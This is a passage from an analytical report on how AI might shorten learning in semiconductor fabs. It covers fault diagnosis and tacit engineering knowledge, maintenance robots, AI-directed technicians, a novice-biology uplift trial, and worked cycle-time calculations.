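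| SemiFA (Kaushik) | Proposing causes in five cases | Language model, with no check of the true cause | 3.60 out of 5 | Imitation of a diagnosis |
| SemiKong (Nguyen and colleagues) | Written questions, mainly on etching | Language models, using experts' criteria | Better than larger general models | Textbook knowledge |
| *Micius-Flash* | Multi-step semiconductor tasks | Developers' own benchmark | 62.4%, against 87.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Mostly research and design |

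*FAB-Bench* (Qian, Yi and colleagues, 2026) is further from fab work than it sounds. Its 200 questions about semiconductor manufacturing are based on papers, patents and industry standards, and they test whether a system can find and combine facts in documents. Engineers need to do this too, but it would not reveal a bad seal.

### Learning from the engineers

In *Subject Matter Experts*, published by the chip industry's trade association, SEMI, members of a 2018 conference panel proposed recording what engineers see, hear and think while they investigate a fall in yield. They imagined engineers talking to an AI assistant while making rounds like hospital doctors. Such an assistant could have recorded the remark about stiff seals if the technician had made it near a microphone instead of at lunch. The panel did not report any trial of the idea.

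A more modest approach is to have senior engineers write down their rules. Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Takes Aim At Chip Industry Workforce Training* describes software from Tignis that lets them write rules for sensor data and attach comments. If a rule raises an alarm ten years later, an engineer who never met its author can see what she was looking for. The description comes from Tignis's head of marketing.

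Experts can write rules for what they know they know. To capture the rest, *Expert Mind* (2026), a system for the energy industry, combines structured interviews with sessions in which experts think aloud while solving a problem. Newcomers' questions can also reveal what the experts forgot to mention. Huang's *AI-Powered LLM for Semiconductor Knowledge Sharing* describes an assistant that answers trainees from company manuals, so that they don't have to keep asking senior engineers, but the paper gives no results. If such an assistant logged the questions it couldn't answer, the fab would have a list of what its manuals lack.

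An AI could also study what experts do instead of relying on their explanations. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mathematics tutors. The researchers gave GPT-4o 320 conversations in which a young pupil had made a mistake, each with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. GPT-4o listed the steps that experts seemed to follow. The researchers compared this list with a three-step guide that other researchers had written after interviewing four expert tutors.

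They then asked 456 people without experience of teaching mathematics to reply to pupils' mistakes, with one of the guides or none. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring:

| Guidance | Average score relative to the experts' replies |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 lower |
| Guide from interviews with experts | 0.43 lower |
| Guide GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations | 0.48 lower |
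| Guide GPT-4o wrote from the conversations | 0.09 higher |

The model found something in the experts' behaviour that the interviews had missed, as Polanyi would have predicted. But its advice beat the interview guide mostly on caring, for instance by reminding novices to praise the pupil's effort. The difference in usefulness, which is closer to what diagnosing a chamber requires, was too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4o also graded the results of its own advice, although Cho and colleagues found much the same when they repeated the analysis with other models.

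GPT-4o did about as well as the interviews without seeing any conversations. Advice on teaching arithmetic is much easier to find online than advice on running a particular etcher, so a model starting in a fab would depend much more on examples. Yield-analysis software might provide them. It could record which charts engineers open, in what order, and which lots they decide to stop, and the fab would later know whether those decisions were right. Cho and colleagues' method might well work on such records, but the tutoring study is only indirect evidence that it would.

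### Working out the cause afresh

An AI that lacks the engineer's memory can still run tests. Suppose a leak test detects 90% of leaks and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The engineer remembers the earlier fault, so before the test she thinks a leak is 50% likely. After a positive result, the probability is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 95%

An AI that considers ten causes equally likely starts by giving a leak a 10% chance, and the same test result raises that to only 67%. A second positive result, from an independent test with the same error rates, raises it to 97%. The AI would also have no reason to check for a leak first, and checking ten equally likely causes one at a time takes about five tests on average, even if every test is perfect.

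Experience partly replaces experiments, so an AI that lacks experience can make up for it by running more experiments. This works well if a test takes an hour. But if the only test is to swap a part and wait five weeks for electrical results, five tests take about half a year. The AI's list of possible causes must also include the true one, and it may leave out a bad batch of seals.

There is little evidence yet that language models are good at this. In the deposition studies, agents often stopped testing once they had an explanation that fitted their data. Dobrovsky and colleagues gave Infineon's agent separate tools for proposing causes and for choosing the next step, and found no consistent benefit. When the agent had to plan ahead, it often listed steps it could not carry out, such as manual electrical testing. Newer models probably reason better, but a person or machine still has to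 do physical work such as opening the chamber.

### Why the data are hard to get and use

In the example, three fabs each saw one bad seal. The tool maker saw all three, but it may not be free to discuss one customer's problems with another. An AI with complete access to a single fab would have one case, and an AI at the tool maker would have all three but not the yield data that showed the damage.

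David Meyer, whose company sells AI to manufacturers, writes in SEMI's *Unlocking AI in Highly Demanding Chip Manufacturing Environments* (2023) that even within a single fab, sensor readings, quality tests and maintenance logs are often in separate databases, and that many fabs are not connected to the internet. A chipmaker can solve these problems if it wants to, for example by running a model on its own computers.

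Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge progress. *LDU-Bench* (2026), a public test on lithography defects, leaves out process logs, recipes and inspection histories because companies rarely release them, so it covers only causes that are visible in an image. TSMC or Samsung could have a system that diagnoses chamber faults better than any published one, and would have good reasons not to disclose it.

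Serious faults are rare, which makes them hard to learn and hard to predict. Suppose a chamber develops a particular fault on one day in 1,000, or about once in three years. If a model catches 99% of these faults but also raises a false alarm on 1% of good days, only about 9% of its alarms are real. Meyer says an engineer who gets an alert first wants to know whether it is real, because stopping a production line is expensive. With so many false alarms, she would soon start ignoring the alerts.

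Automatic methods for choosing inputs can drop some of the most useful signals. For example, they will drop a cooling-water flow that has never changed, because it can't explain any past variation in yield. But Meyer points out that a sudden change in such a signal is very likely to cause serious trouble. Engineers know this because they know what the water is for.

Old data can also mislead a model, because normal readings may look like faults after an upgrade or the introduction of a new product. *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (2026) presents a method that detects the change and shows how the model's use of each sensor has shifted, but a human operator decides whether the change is harmless. People also have to tell a model which data to ignore. Tignis's marketing head gives the example of test chips, which do not represent normal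 production.

Finally, the experts may not want to help. The SEMI panel blamed slow progress partly on people attached to solutions they had introduced. Semiconductor Engineering reports that some older fabs worry about job losses and that their staff might refuse even to meet a company that sells automation. Engineers also have a financial reason to keep quiet, since someone whom a Chinese rival would pay far more loses some bargaining power by dictating her experience into a database. TSMC's awards for outstanding trade secrets presumably encourage engineers to share what they know.

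### Can some of it never be written down?

Polanyi's claim was about what people can put into words, but a model can learn a pattern that no one has described if it shows in the data. Kaushik's image model learned to recognise defect patterns from labelled examples. With enough labelled leaks, a model could likewise learn to detect the slight change in a pressure signal that an experienced engineer notices but can't describe. The model might not be able to describe the change either, but it would still alert the fab.

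However, even a very intelligent AI cannot recover a difference from the data if no sensor records it. Suppose a pressure reading slowly rises by 1%. Either the pressure has risen or the sensor has drifted, and both produce the same readings. *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026) reports a test of this problem on simulated data. With one signal, the method correctly attributed only 2 of 207 cases of drift to the sensor. Adding a second signal raised the share of all detected events that the method explained correctly from 91.2% to 99.0%.

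The stiff seal is an example. Only the technician's fingers registered the stiffness, so a model could not have detected it from the logs. It could have detected the leak, but only after some wafers were ruined. The stiffness can be described, though, and a supplier could measure it with a simple gauge once somebody knew that it mattered. Much of what engineers call feel is probably like this, so the limits are the cost of sensors and the difficulty of knowing where to put them.

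What Collins calls collective knowledge, such as judging when to stop a drifting tool, is the hardest for AI to learn. A model could learn from records of past decisions to predict what the fab would have done last year. But if a large customer then becomes less tolerant of slow chips, those records are out of date. The engineers hear about the change from a manager in a corridor, while the model will keep recommending last year's decision until someone gives it that information.

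## Who would do the manual work: robots or people directed by AI

An AI that traced a fault to a leaking seal would still need a person or a robot to open the chamber and replace the seal. Modern fabs have automated nearly all wafer transport, so the remaining manual jobs are mostly ones that engineers found hard to automate.

### What people still do by hand

Much of this work is maintaining tools. Technicians open chambers to clean them and replace parts that the plasma has worn away. They level the plates that hold the wafers and realign small robot arms that move wafers inside a tool. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Using Predictive Maintenance To Boost IC Manufacturing Efficiency*, Patrick Pannese of PDF Solutions, which sells software to fabs, describes one such arm that should last for 11 million movements and makes 86,000 a day. It would fail after about four months, so the fab services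 it every 90 days.

Technicians also look for leaks and check wiring, safety interlocks, cables and circuit boards, which Applied Materials' *Tool Talk* says people can miss because they are hard to see. Installing a new tool is heavier work. For a tool that cleans wafers in liquid, ManufacturingTomorrow's *Partner with an Expert to Ensure Wet Process Cleaning Equipment Success* describes checking that the tool will fit through every lift and doorway, placing supports correctly under the raised floor, and connecting the water, chemicals and drains without leaks.

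Below the clean room is the sub-fab, a cramped space full of pumps, pipes and support equipment. The pump maker Edwards reports in *Foundry avoids a batch wafer loss by eliminating risk in subfab* that monitoring the pumps let one fab's sub-fab team give the people upstairs six weeks' notice of maintenance. Such notice makes the maintenance easier to schedule, but someone still has to do it.

People also unpack deliveries and move materials between floors, and in older fabs they push wafers on carts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*.

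Maintenance is expensive mainly because the tool can't process wafers while it is being serviced. Pannese puts the cost of taking one fast tool out of service for a day at about $21 million, based on 7,200 wafers (300 an hour) at $3,000 each. This is far too high for most tools, because the wafers are only delayed and can often go through another machine. The estimate would be more accurate for a tool that limits the output of the whole fab.

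### Cleaning one chamber

Etching leaves a polymer on the chamber walls. After thousands of wafers, the polymer can shed particles or alter the plasma. Fabs remove most of it without opening the chamber. For simple cases, Plasma-Therm's *Chamber Cleaning* suggests running an oxygen plasma for 20 to 30 minutes after every 10 hours of etching. Eventually a technician has to open the chamber for a "wet clean". People once dipped the parts in acid, but today the only liquid is usually purified water on a lint-free cloth.

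Someone first has to decide when to clean a machine. Fabs often count hours of plasma use, but according to Semiconductor Engineering's article, most maintenance schedules still rest on field experience and can give inconsistent results on different machines. Waiting too long risks putting particles on wafers, but cleaning before it is needed wastes production time.

The technician flushes out the process gases, lets in air or nitrogen until the chamber reaches atmospheric pressure, and unbolts the lid. She lifts out the wall liners and the ring that surrounds the wafer. These parts are often brittle and fit closely, and if one sticks, she can feel whether it is jammed on one side. She wipes the walls hard enough to remove the polymer without scratching the protective coating, and stops when the cloth comes away clean.

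She then fits a new ring around the wafer's position. If the ring is slightly off centre, the plasma at the wafer's edge will be uneven and chips there may fail. After that she seats the sealing ring, closes the lid and pumps out the air.

To test for a leak, the technician closes the valves and watches how fast the pressure rises. Applied Materials describes this as a quick check that doesn't disturb the parts inside, but the result can be ambiguous. Air leaking in raises the pressure at a steady rate, while moisture evaporating from the freshly wiped walls raises it more and more slowly. If she can't tell which it is, she can keep pumping for a few hours in the hope that it's only moisture, or open the chamber again and lose most of a day.

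A clean chamber also etches differently from a used one. Purdue University's *Tutorial on Etching* explains that a mechanical clean can strip a film from the walls, which slows the next chlorine etch. The etch rate settles after about 300 seconds of etching. The technician therefore runs dummy wafers, measures the etch rate and counts particles on test wafers. Somebody then has to decide whether the chamber behaves enough like it did before, a kind of judgement Collins calls collective.

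This often goes wrong. Nasscom Community's *Chipmakers Achieve Higher Equipment Availability with WCO*, which Lam Research wrote in 2021 to sell a maintenance service, reports that a clean took about 35 steps in 2000 and can now take more than 150, and that the failure rate can be as high as 30%. If the steps fail independently, a 30% failure rate over 150 steps means that each step goes wrong about once in 420 times. At that rate, a 35-step clean would fail only 8% of the time. The added steps could therefore make cleans fail almost four times as often, even if technicians are as careful as they were in 2000.

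Lam also says that as many as 100% of the technicians who do this work leave within 18 months. That is presumably the worst case, and Lam has a reason to mention it because it sells instructions for beginners. But if it is even roughly true of some fabs, people with about a year's experience do much of the chamber cleaning there, so the know-how it requires can't all take a decade to learn.

### What robots do now

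Several chipmakers have announced robots for this kind of work, but only two of the robots below were in routine use in late 2026:

| Robot or plan | Work | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Lam's Dextro | Cleaning chambers and fitting parts, with a technician operating it | In use at several fabs |
| Spot at GlobalFoundries | Inspecting equipment in the sub-fab | In use |
| STMicroelectronics' humanoids | Loading wafer carriers in older fabs | One demonstrated, more than 100 planned |
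| Atlas at GlobalFoundries | Still to be chosen | Trial due in early 2027 |
| Samsung's fab robots | Preventive maintenance first | In early development |
| Shared charging standard | Letting different robots use the same chargers | In early discussions |

Dextro, a robot Lam introduced in 2024, comes closest to doing a maintenance technician's work. Plant Services' *Maintenance Mindset* describes it as a robot arm on a mobile unit, with exchangeable tools. It fits and secures parts and removes polymer from chamber walls, a job for which people can need heavy breathing gear. Notebookcheck reports that it places parts more than twice as accurately as people do and maintains 50 to 100 chambers that need monthly maintenance. If that figure is for one robot, it handles two or three chambers a day.

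These are Lam's claims about its own product, but they are plausible because placing a ring accurately is a measuring problem that doesn't require a human sense of touch. Dextro replaces some of technicians' manual skill but little of their judgement, since, as Tom's Hardware's *Lam Research unveils Dextro, a maintenance robot for fabs* points out, they still control it. At launch it worked with only two families of Lam's etchers.

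Spot is a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, has used it in Vermont for more than four years. It chose Spot because putting sensors on every machine would have cost too much, according to Boston Dynamics' *Global Foundries Case Study*. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* reports that two Spots in Singapore have covered nearly 900 km and carried out more than 90,000 inspections since April. They completed 99% of their missions. IBTimes Australia's *Robot Dog Spot Logs 90,000 Inspections as Boston Dynamics Expands GlobalFoundries Deal* adds that GlobalFoundries transferred 875 routine inspections to the robots in two weeks.

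These figures count inspections, not faults found, and Spot doesn't repair anything. But it records readings that a fab with few fixed sensors would otherwise lack, which could help an AI learn from the fab's data.

Boston Dynamics' humanoid, Atlas, is at a much earlier stage. Boston Dynamics (2026) announced the product version in January and said that Hyundai and Google DeepMind would get the first robots. GlobalFoundries and Boston Dynamics will start their trial by working out which jobs in a chip plant might suit a humanoid.

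STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, has shown a video of a humanoid loading a wafer carrier into a tool, and it expects to use more than 100 humanoids over the next few years. The newest fabs already do this job with specialised equipment, according to Tom's Hardware (*STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe*). Humanoids would help old fabs catch up without being rebuilt, which would cost too much. This use of humanoids doesn't show that they could replace maintenance technicians.

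Samsung's plans are more ambitious. *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company is starting with preventive maintenance because that still depends heavily on engineers. According to *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026), the team became permanent on 1 September and is still defining the robots' routes, their work areas and how to store parts. Each kind of tool has its own parts layout and maintenance procedures, so Samsung must standardise the procedures before robots can carry them out. Standardising them would be useful even if the robots worked poorly, because it means writing down what technicians do.

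Samsung has said it will turn its plants into AI-powered autonomous factories by 2030, and SK hynix, another Korean memory maker, has a similar plan. Fabs where people rarely walk the production floor seem possible by then, because the newest ones are already close. But robots seem unlikely to also clean the chambers, replace the pumps and install the tools by then if Samsung was still planning its robots' routes in September 2026.

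Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are discussing a charging standard for robots, with common batteries, connectors and software, so that a fab doesn't need separate chargers for each model. This is a modest sign that chipmakers expect to buy many robots from different suppliers. The industry first discussed robot standards about ten years ago and made little progress. Chipmakers now have more money to spend on automation and more reason to increase the output of their existing fabs.

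Tools could also do some of the work themselves. Russell Dover of Lam told Semiconductor Engineering that AI on a tool can monitor when parts need changing and then enable the tool to change them. A tool that can replace its own worn ring under vacuum doesn't need a technician or a robot to open it for that job. Someone would still have to repair the ring-changing mechanism, but probably much less often.

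### Whether robots lack hands or brains

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoid robots are not very useful yet. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI testing organisation METR, thinks software is the main limit. She compares humanoids to self-driving cars, which she thinks were held back more by their "brains" than by the vehicles. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, so if she is right, better software could make many existing machines useful at once.

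Timothy Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, thinks robot bodies are a long way from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to hold something without crushing it. Robots also need to be durable. Lee imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days, whereas human bodies can work for decades and heal from cuts on their fingers.

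The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that dexterity depends heavily on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors sensitive to light touch, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In an experiment he describes, a woman picked up and lit a match in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled and took four times as long, even though she could still see and could feel the rest of her hand. Brooks also says that nobody has built jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work, so most factory robots still use two flat jaws or suction cups.

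His main point, though, is that the training data leave out touch. Companies such as Tesla and Figure train humanoids on videos of people working, which don't record what the workers feel. When AI systems learned to recognise speech and images, people already had good ways to record sound and pictures, but there is no comparable way to record touch and play it back. If Brooks is right, more computing power and more video won't be enough. This puts him partly on both sides of the dispute, since the software can't learn dexterity until someone builds better hands or gloves to collect the data.

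Brooks wrote in September 2025 that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with the view of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had called it "a few-years-away problem" six months earlier. Both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia makes chips for robots and Brooks's company makes wheeled robots that compete with humanoids for warehouse work. By late 2026, humanoids in chip fabs had only been demonstrated or scheduled for trials, which is too little evidence to settle the question.

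Touch may matter less than Brooks suggests. Surgeons already operate through robots that give them little or no sense of touch, relying mostly on what they see. Robots can also have sensors that people lack, such as the lasers on self-driving cars. But a surgeon using such a robot has years of training, and the instruments are designed for surgery.

A fab is also an easier place for robots than a home. Its tools don't move, the lighting is good and thousands of chambers are nearly identical. Toolmakers can redesign parts so that a simple gripper can hold them, and Lee himself suggests that cheap robots with poor hands could do most tasks if machines had bigger knobs. Dextro, which has no fingers, already does part of a chamber clean. Brooks expects plenty of robots called humanoids in fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's humanoids.

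The purchase price of robots is also less of an obstacle in a fab. If a fab bought one for each of its 1,000 technicians at $1 million apiece, the total would be $1 billion, about 5% of the cost of a $20 billion fab. Reliability would matter far more. If each robot broke down once a week, the fab would need skilled people or other robots to repair about 143 a day.

The hardest jobs for robots are probably the irregular ones, such as finding a loose cable behind a panel or fitting a pipe in a crowded sub-fab. Having an experienced technician try these jobs by remotely controlling a robot, with only its cameras and sensors to guide her, would help show whether hardware or software is the limit. Better software could take over the jobs she managed to do, but the others would require a robot with better hardware.

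### People with cameras and earpieces

The alternative to robots is for people to do the manual work while an AI supplies the knowledge. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the AI research group Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that this will come before robots replace manual workers, because it needs progress only in software. Workers would wear cameras and microphones. An AI would watch what they do, advise them in real time, coordinate many people on one project and use the recordings to improve the whole process.

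Davidson and Hadshar estimate that directing human labour in this way could increase the world's physical output about tenfold. The best manual workers are up to twice as productive as the average, and the best firms about three times, so AI might bring everyone else up to those levels. The manual workforce might also double as AI took over office work. These factors multiply to 12, which they round to 10. They call their note rough and are uncertain about the size of each factor. The calculation also assumes that the gains from better workers and better firms are separate, although good firms may be productive partly because they have good workers.

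A tenfold gain would not apply to an existing advanced fab, where machines do most of the production. According to Semiconductor Engineering, tools in a state-of-the-art fab are now productive more than 80% of the time, so even perfect maintenance could raise their output by at most a quarter. The main benefit of AI direction in a fab would be needing fewer experienced people, and for less time, which would make it easier to open new fabs.

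Cotra asks how soon an AI could replace specialised fab workers with unskilled people wearing head cameras and earpieces. Lee agrees this could be possible at least a decade before robots can do everything people do, though he thinks it would take far more people than the thousand she suggests. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

Lam already sells a simple version of this. Its maintenance service gives technicians on-screen instructions in their own language for every step, a cart with the right tools, and an expert who investigates mistakes. Lam says that at one chipmaker with high staff turnover, new employees followed the instructions and soon cleaned chambers consistently. It gives no figures, and the better tools and expert support may explain part of the result.

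A person directed by AI would also have a sense of touch, which robots lack. But a novice might feel a stiff seal, like the faulty one in chamber B, and think it was normal. An AI could ask her how the seal felt, or have her compare it with an old one, but only if it knew that stiffness mattered.

### A test with novices in a biology laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI advice can make up for missing manual experience comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions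 over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, about a month of full-time work.

Only four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The other results were a little better for the models. In growing cells, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with models also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that combined all the tasks. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have lowered the chances of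 success or more than doubled them.

The trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish the core tasks. With the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It shows that the models didn't turn many novices into competent laboratory workers, but it can't show that the models were useless.

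Both groups of participants rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video can show what a skilled movement looks like. The people who used the models most did no better at growing cells than the rest. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, so the AI couldn't see what they were doing wrong. In one task that involved choosing and joining pieces of DNA, the models often recommended the wrong materials.

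### How far this carries over to fabs

The trial tested an assistant that people could consult, not an AI that watches them and tells them what to do next. An AI directing the work wouldn't have to wait for a novice to notice her mistake. Fab technicians also have written procedures, while the participants had only a goal and had to find out which materials to use. A leak test gives a result within the hour, whereas someone growing cells may wait days to learn that the cells are contaminated.

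A fab would be harder in other ways. Participants could try each task as many times as they liked, but a technician who scratches a chamber wall may spoil an expensive part and stop a tool for a day. Participants could also watch free videos of common laboratory techniques, but few public videos show how to clean a particular etcher. An AI director would need the toolmaker's instructions and preferably recordings of its best technicians at work.

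Newer models would probably recommend fewer wrong materials and understand pictures better. The trial's participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 came out two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate for later models, or for models connected to better tools. Better models might not help as much with the physical work, since a novice can know exactly how to seat a seal and still do it badly the first ten times.

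Even so, more than half of the people without language models learned to grow cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Some hand skills are evidently easier to learn than experts think. Directing people with AI would probably work soonest for routine chamber cleaning, where each step has a written instruction and a test at the end, and last for installing a new kind of tool, where nobody has written the instructions yet.

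A chipmaker could test quite cheaply whether AI direction helps technicians by randomly assigning them to work with or without it. If AI direction cut the failure rate of chamber cleans from 30% to 15%, about 120 cleans in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. With 50 to 100 chambers that each need cleaning once a month, the trial would take three to five months.

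## How much AI could shorten the learning curve

An AI that diagnosed faults and directed technicians would still have to wait for wafers. A simple formula shows how much the waiting matters:

learning time = number of sequential cycles × (wafer time + measuring time + thinking time)

A cycle is sequential if it can't start until the result of an earlier one is known. Trying five furnace times on one lot is one cycle, but if engineers need the result before they can tune the next etch, the etch is a second cycle. Wafer time runs from the changed step until the wafers are ready to measure. Thinking time is the time people spend working with the results, from analysing them to agreeing on the next experiment.

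### A worked example

Suppose a process needs 24 sequential cycles of 60 days each, with 50 days spent processing and measuring wafers and 10 spent thinking. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real fab.

| Change (each added to the one before) | Calculation | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 × 60 days | 3.9 years |
| Thinking becomes instant | 24 × 50 days | 3.3 years |
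| Half as many cycles | 12 × 50 days | 1.6 years |
| Half of those cycles become 10-day short loops | 6 × 50 + 6 × 10 days | 1.0 year |

A short loop is an experiment that runs only a few steps of the process. Even instant thinking saves only a sixth of the time, about eight months. The other two changes save more than two years, and they depend on AI making better choices rather than faster ones.

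### How long a cycle takes

Fabs usually measure wafer processing time in days per mask layer, where each layer is one pass through deposition, lithography and etching. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* (2017) gives an average of 1 to 1.5 days per layer, and 0.8 at the best fabs. It estimates that a wafer takes about 40 days at 28 nm and 80 to 85 days at 7 nm. EmbeddedRelated cites other figures, including 2.5 days per layer from a 2010 survey, and estimates 1 to 2 days, probably nearer 2. It also cites the American industry association's figure of 14 to 20 weeks for a wafer on an advanced process. Rapidus gave 120 days as typical for 2 nm, which is about 17 weeks and in the middle of that range.

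A 60-day cycle therefore makes sense only as an average over some full passes through a 2 nm process and many partial ones.

Wafers spend most of this time in queues. For a single tool, a standard approximation is

waiting time = processing time × V × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of time the tool is busy and V measures how irregular the arrivals and processing times are. If V is 0.5, a lot at a tool that is busy 90% of the time waits 4.5 times as long as its processing takes. At 50% it waits only half as long as its processing takes. A fab can buy speed by leaving its tools idle, but chipmakers with $20 billion factories rarely want to.

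Measurement time varies a lot. Chip History's *Faster learning cycles* describes chipmakers that saved money by centralising or outsourcing their analysis laboratories, which lengthened the wait for results from a day or less to one or two weeks. In the worst case, this adds 13 days per cycle, or about ten months over 24 sequential cycles. Failure analysis that requires engineers to strip a chip layer by layer to find the defect can take several weeks, according to Semiconductor Digest.

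Thinking time is the hardest to estimate, and the 10 days in the example is a guess. McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* says that reviews of process changes take 9 to 12 months and that AI can cut the approval time by up to 20%, or about two months. But these reviews include running several lots of wafers, so much of the time is presumably wafer time.

### Why parallel experiments help only up to a point

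A fab can run many experiments at once, and AI could plan more of them than engineers could, but the benefit of adding experiments to each round shrinks quickly. Suppose engineers want the best of 1,024 possible values for one setting, and each round of wafers shows which of several equal parts of the remaining range contains it. Splitting the range into 2 parts per round takes ten rounds, 4 parts takes five, and 32 parts takes two.

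| Wafers per round | Rounds needed | Total wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 32 | 2 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 |

Cutting ten rounds to two takes about three times as many wafers. Removing one more round takes 16 times as many again.

Random variation makes this worse. If identical wafers differ in yield with a standard deviation of s, detecting a difference of d takes about 16 × (s/d)² wafers in each group, by the usual statistical standards. To detect a gain of 2 percentage points, engineers need 64 wafers per group when s is 4 points and 16 when s is 2. Bohn (1995), in *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, used yield data from five plants to simulate the same experiment in each, and found high levels of noise in all but the best. A noisy fab has to use much of its capacity for parallel experiments to repeat the same test. So an AI that made tools run more consistently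 might speed up learning more than one that designed better experiments.

One fault can also hide another. If a bad film breaks most of the wires on a chip, the fab can't find out whether the transistors underneath are fast enough until it fixes the wires, however many wafers it runs.

### Ways to need fewer long cycles

Some evidence suggests that AI could speed up learning by choosing experiments better. In the etching game, an engineer and an algorithm together reached the target at half the cost of the best engineer alone. But the game simulated only one process step, and the algorithm that tuned an industrial laser took about as long as an engineer usually does. Halving the number of cycles for a whole process is plausible but unproven, and noise and hidden faults limit the possible gain.

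The evidence is clearer for short loops, which run only part of the manufacturing process. Converge Digest (2025) reports that Rapidus had results from its first 2 nm transistors 12 days after starting the first lot. Those wafers presumably skipped most of the wiring layers, which are added after the transistors. A fab could also test late steps on half-finished wafers. Some chipmakers already store partly processed wafers, and EmbeddedRelated quotes one as saying it could finish them in as little as five weeks.

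A short loop can't show how a step affects the steps the loop leaves out. For example, a film can pass its own tests and a short loop, then peel off hundreds of steps later. AI could help by predicting which steps are likely to interact, so that engineers can save full passes for those steps. But the more a new process depends on such interactions, the smaller the share of its cycles that can be short.

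Simulation could replace some cycles. In the September 2026 article *Manufacturing Intelligence*, Shiely says simulation should define what is worth trying, while measurements on real wafers check its results. He thinks no amount of simulation can replace those measurements, even though he works for Siemens, which sells simulation software. A simulator also can't reveal a fault, such as an impurity in a new chemical, if nobody included the relevant physics. Shiely expects the bottleneck to move from running experiments to deciding which results to trust.

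### Ways to make each cycle faster

Faster measurement mostly requires money. According to Chip History, companies that slowed their laboratories put billions of dollars of development at risk to save less than a hundred million. AI can sort images quickly, and software that estimates a film's thickness from sensor data can replace some measurements. But if measurement takes 10 of the 50 days left in the example after thinking becomes instant, eliminating it shortens that time by only a fifth.

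Priority lots, which go to the front of every queue, save much more time. Rapidus promises 50 days for a normal 2 nm lot and 15 for an urgent one. But no lot can finish faster than its processing time allows. A reader's comment under Semiconductor Engineering's article says fabs often aim for two to three times the theoretical minimum, so a 120-day cycle would imply a minimum of 40 to 60 days. If that is right, Rapidus needs faster processing as well as shorter queues to reach 15. Priority also works only for a few lots, because they save time by moving ahead of the others.

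The industry has long wanted shorter cycles. IRDS's *Factory Integration* (2023), an industry roadmap, set a goal of halving the cycle time for the wafers used in today's leading fabs and said that progress would be somewhat delayed. An AI developer in a hurry might pay for a half-empty fab to shorten cycles. But Ishimaru, of Rapidus, writes that even when wafers move fast, it isn't easy to improve yield quickly by conventional methods, and that the fab must also collect and analyse more data. He claims in his slides that processing wafers one at a time produces 100 times as much data. More readings from each wafer should help engineers find the causes of low yield, but they are not the same as more cycles. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* adds that processing wafers singly makes production more expensive.

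### More fabs, and AI copies that share what they learn

TSMC is aiming to make 2 nm chips at five facilities within the first year of production, which Tom's Hardware calls unprecedented. Five fabs can run five times as many experiments as one and will encounter rare faults about five times as often. But each wafer takes just as long to process, so the extra fabs hardly speed up learning when each experiment depends on the results of the last.

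Copies of one AI could run all five and share each lesson within seconds. This would save less than it might seem, because Intel's sites already adopted each change together, normally within a week. It would help more where companies must keep teams close together. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company gives its newest process priority for land in Taiwan because increasing production requires close integration with research. If AI copies could provide that integration from anywhere, companies might start new processes in several countries at once.

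Two things limit the benefit of sharing lessons. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that some lessons apply only where engineers learned them, because tools and buildings differ. Copies of the same model would also probably make the same mistakes. If one copy stops investigating too early, as the agents in the deposition studies did, the other four might well stop at the same wrong explanation.

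### Failures that only time reveals

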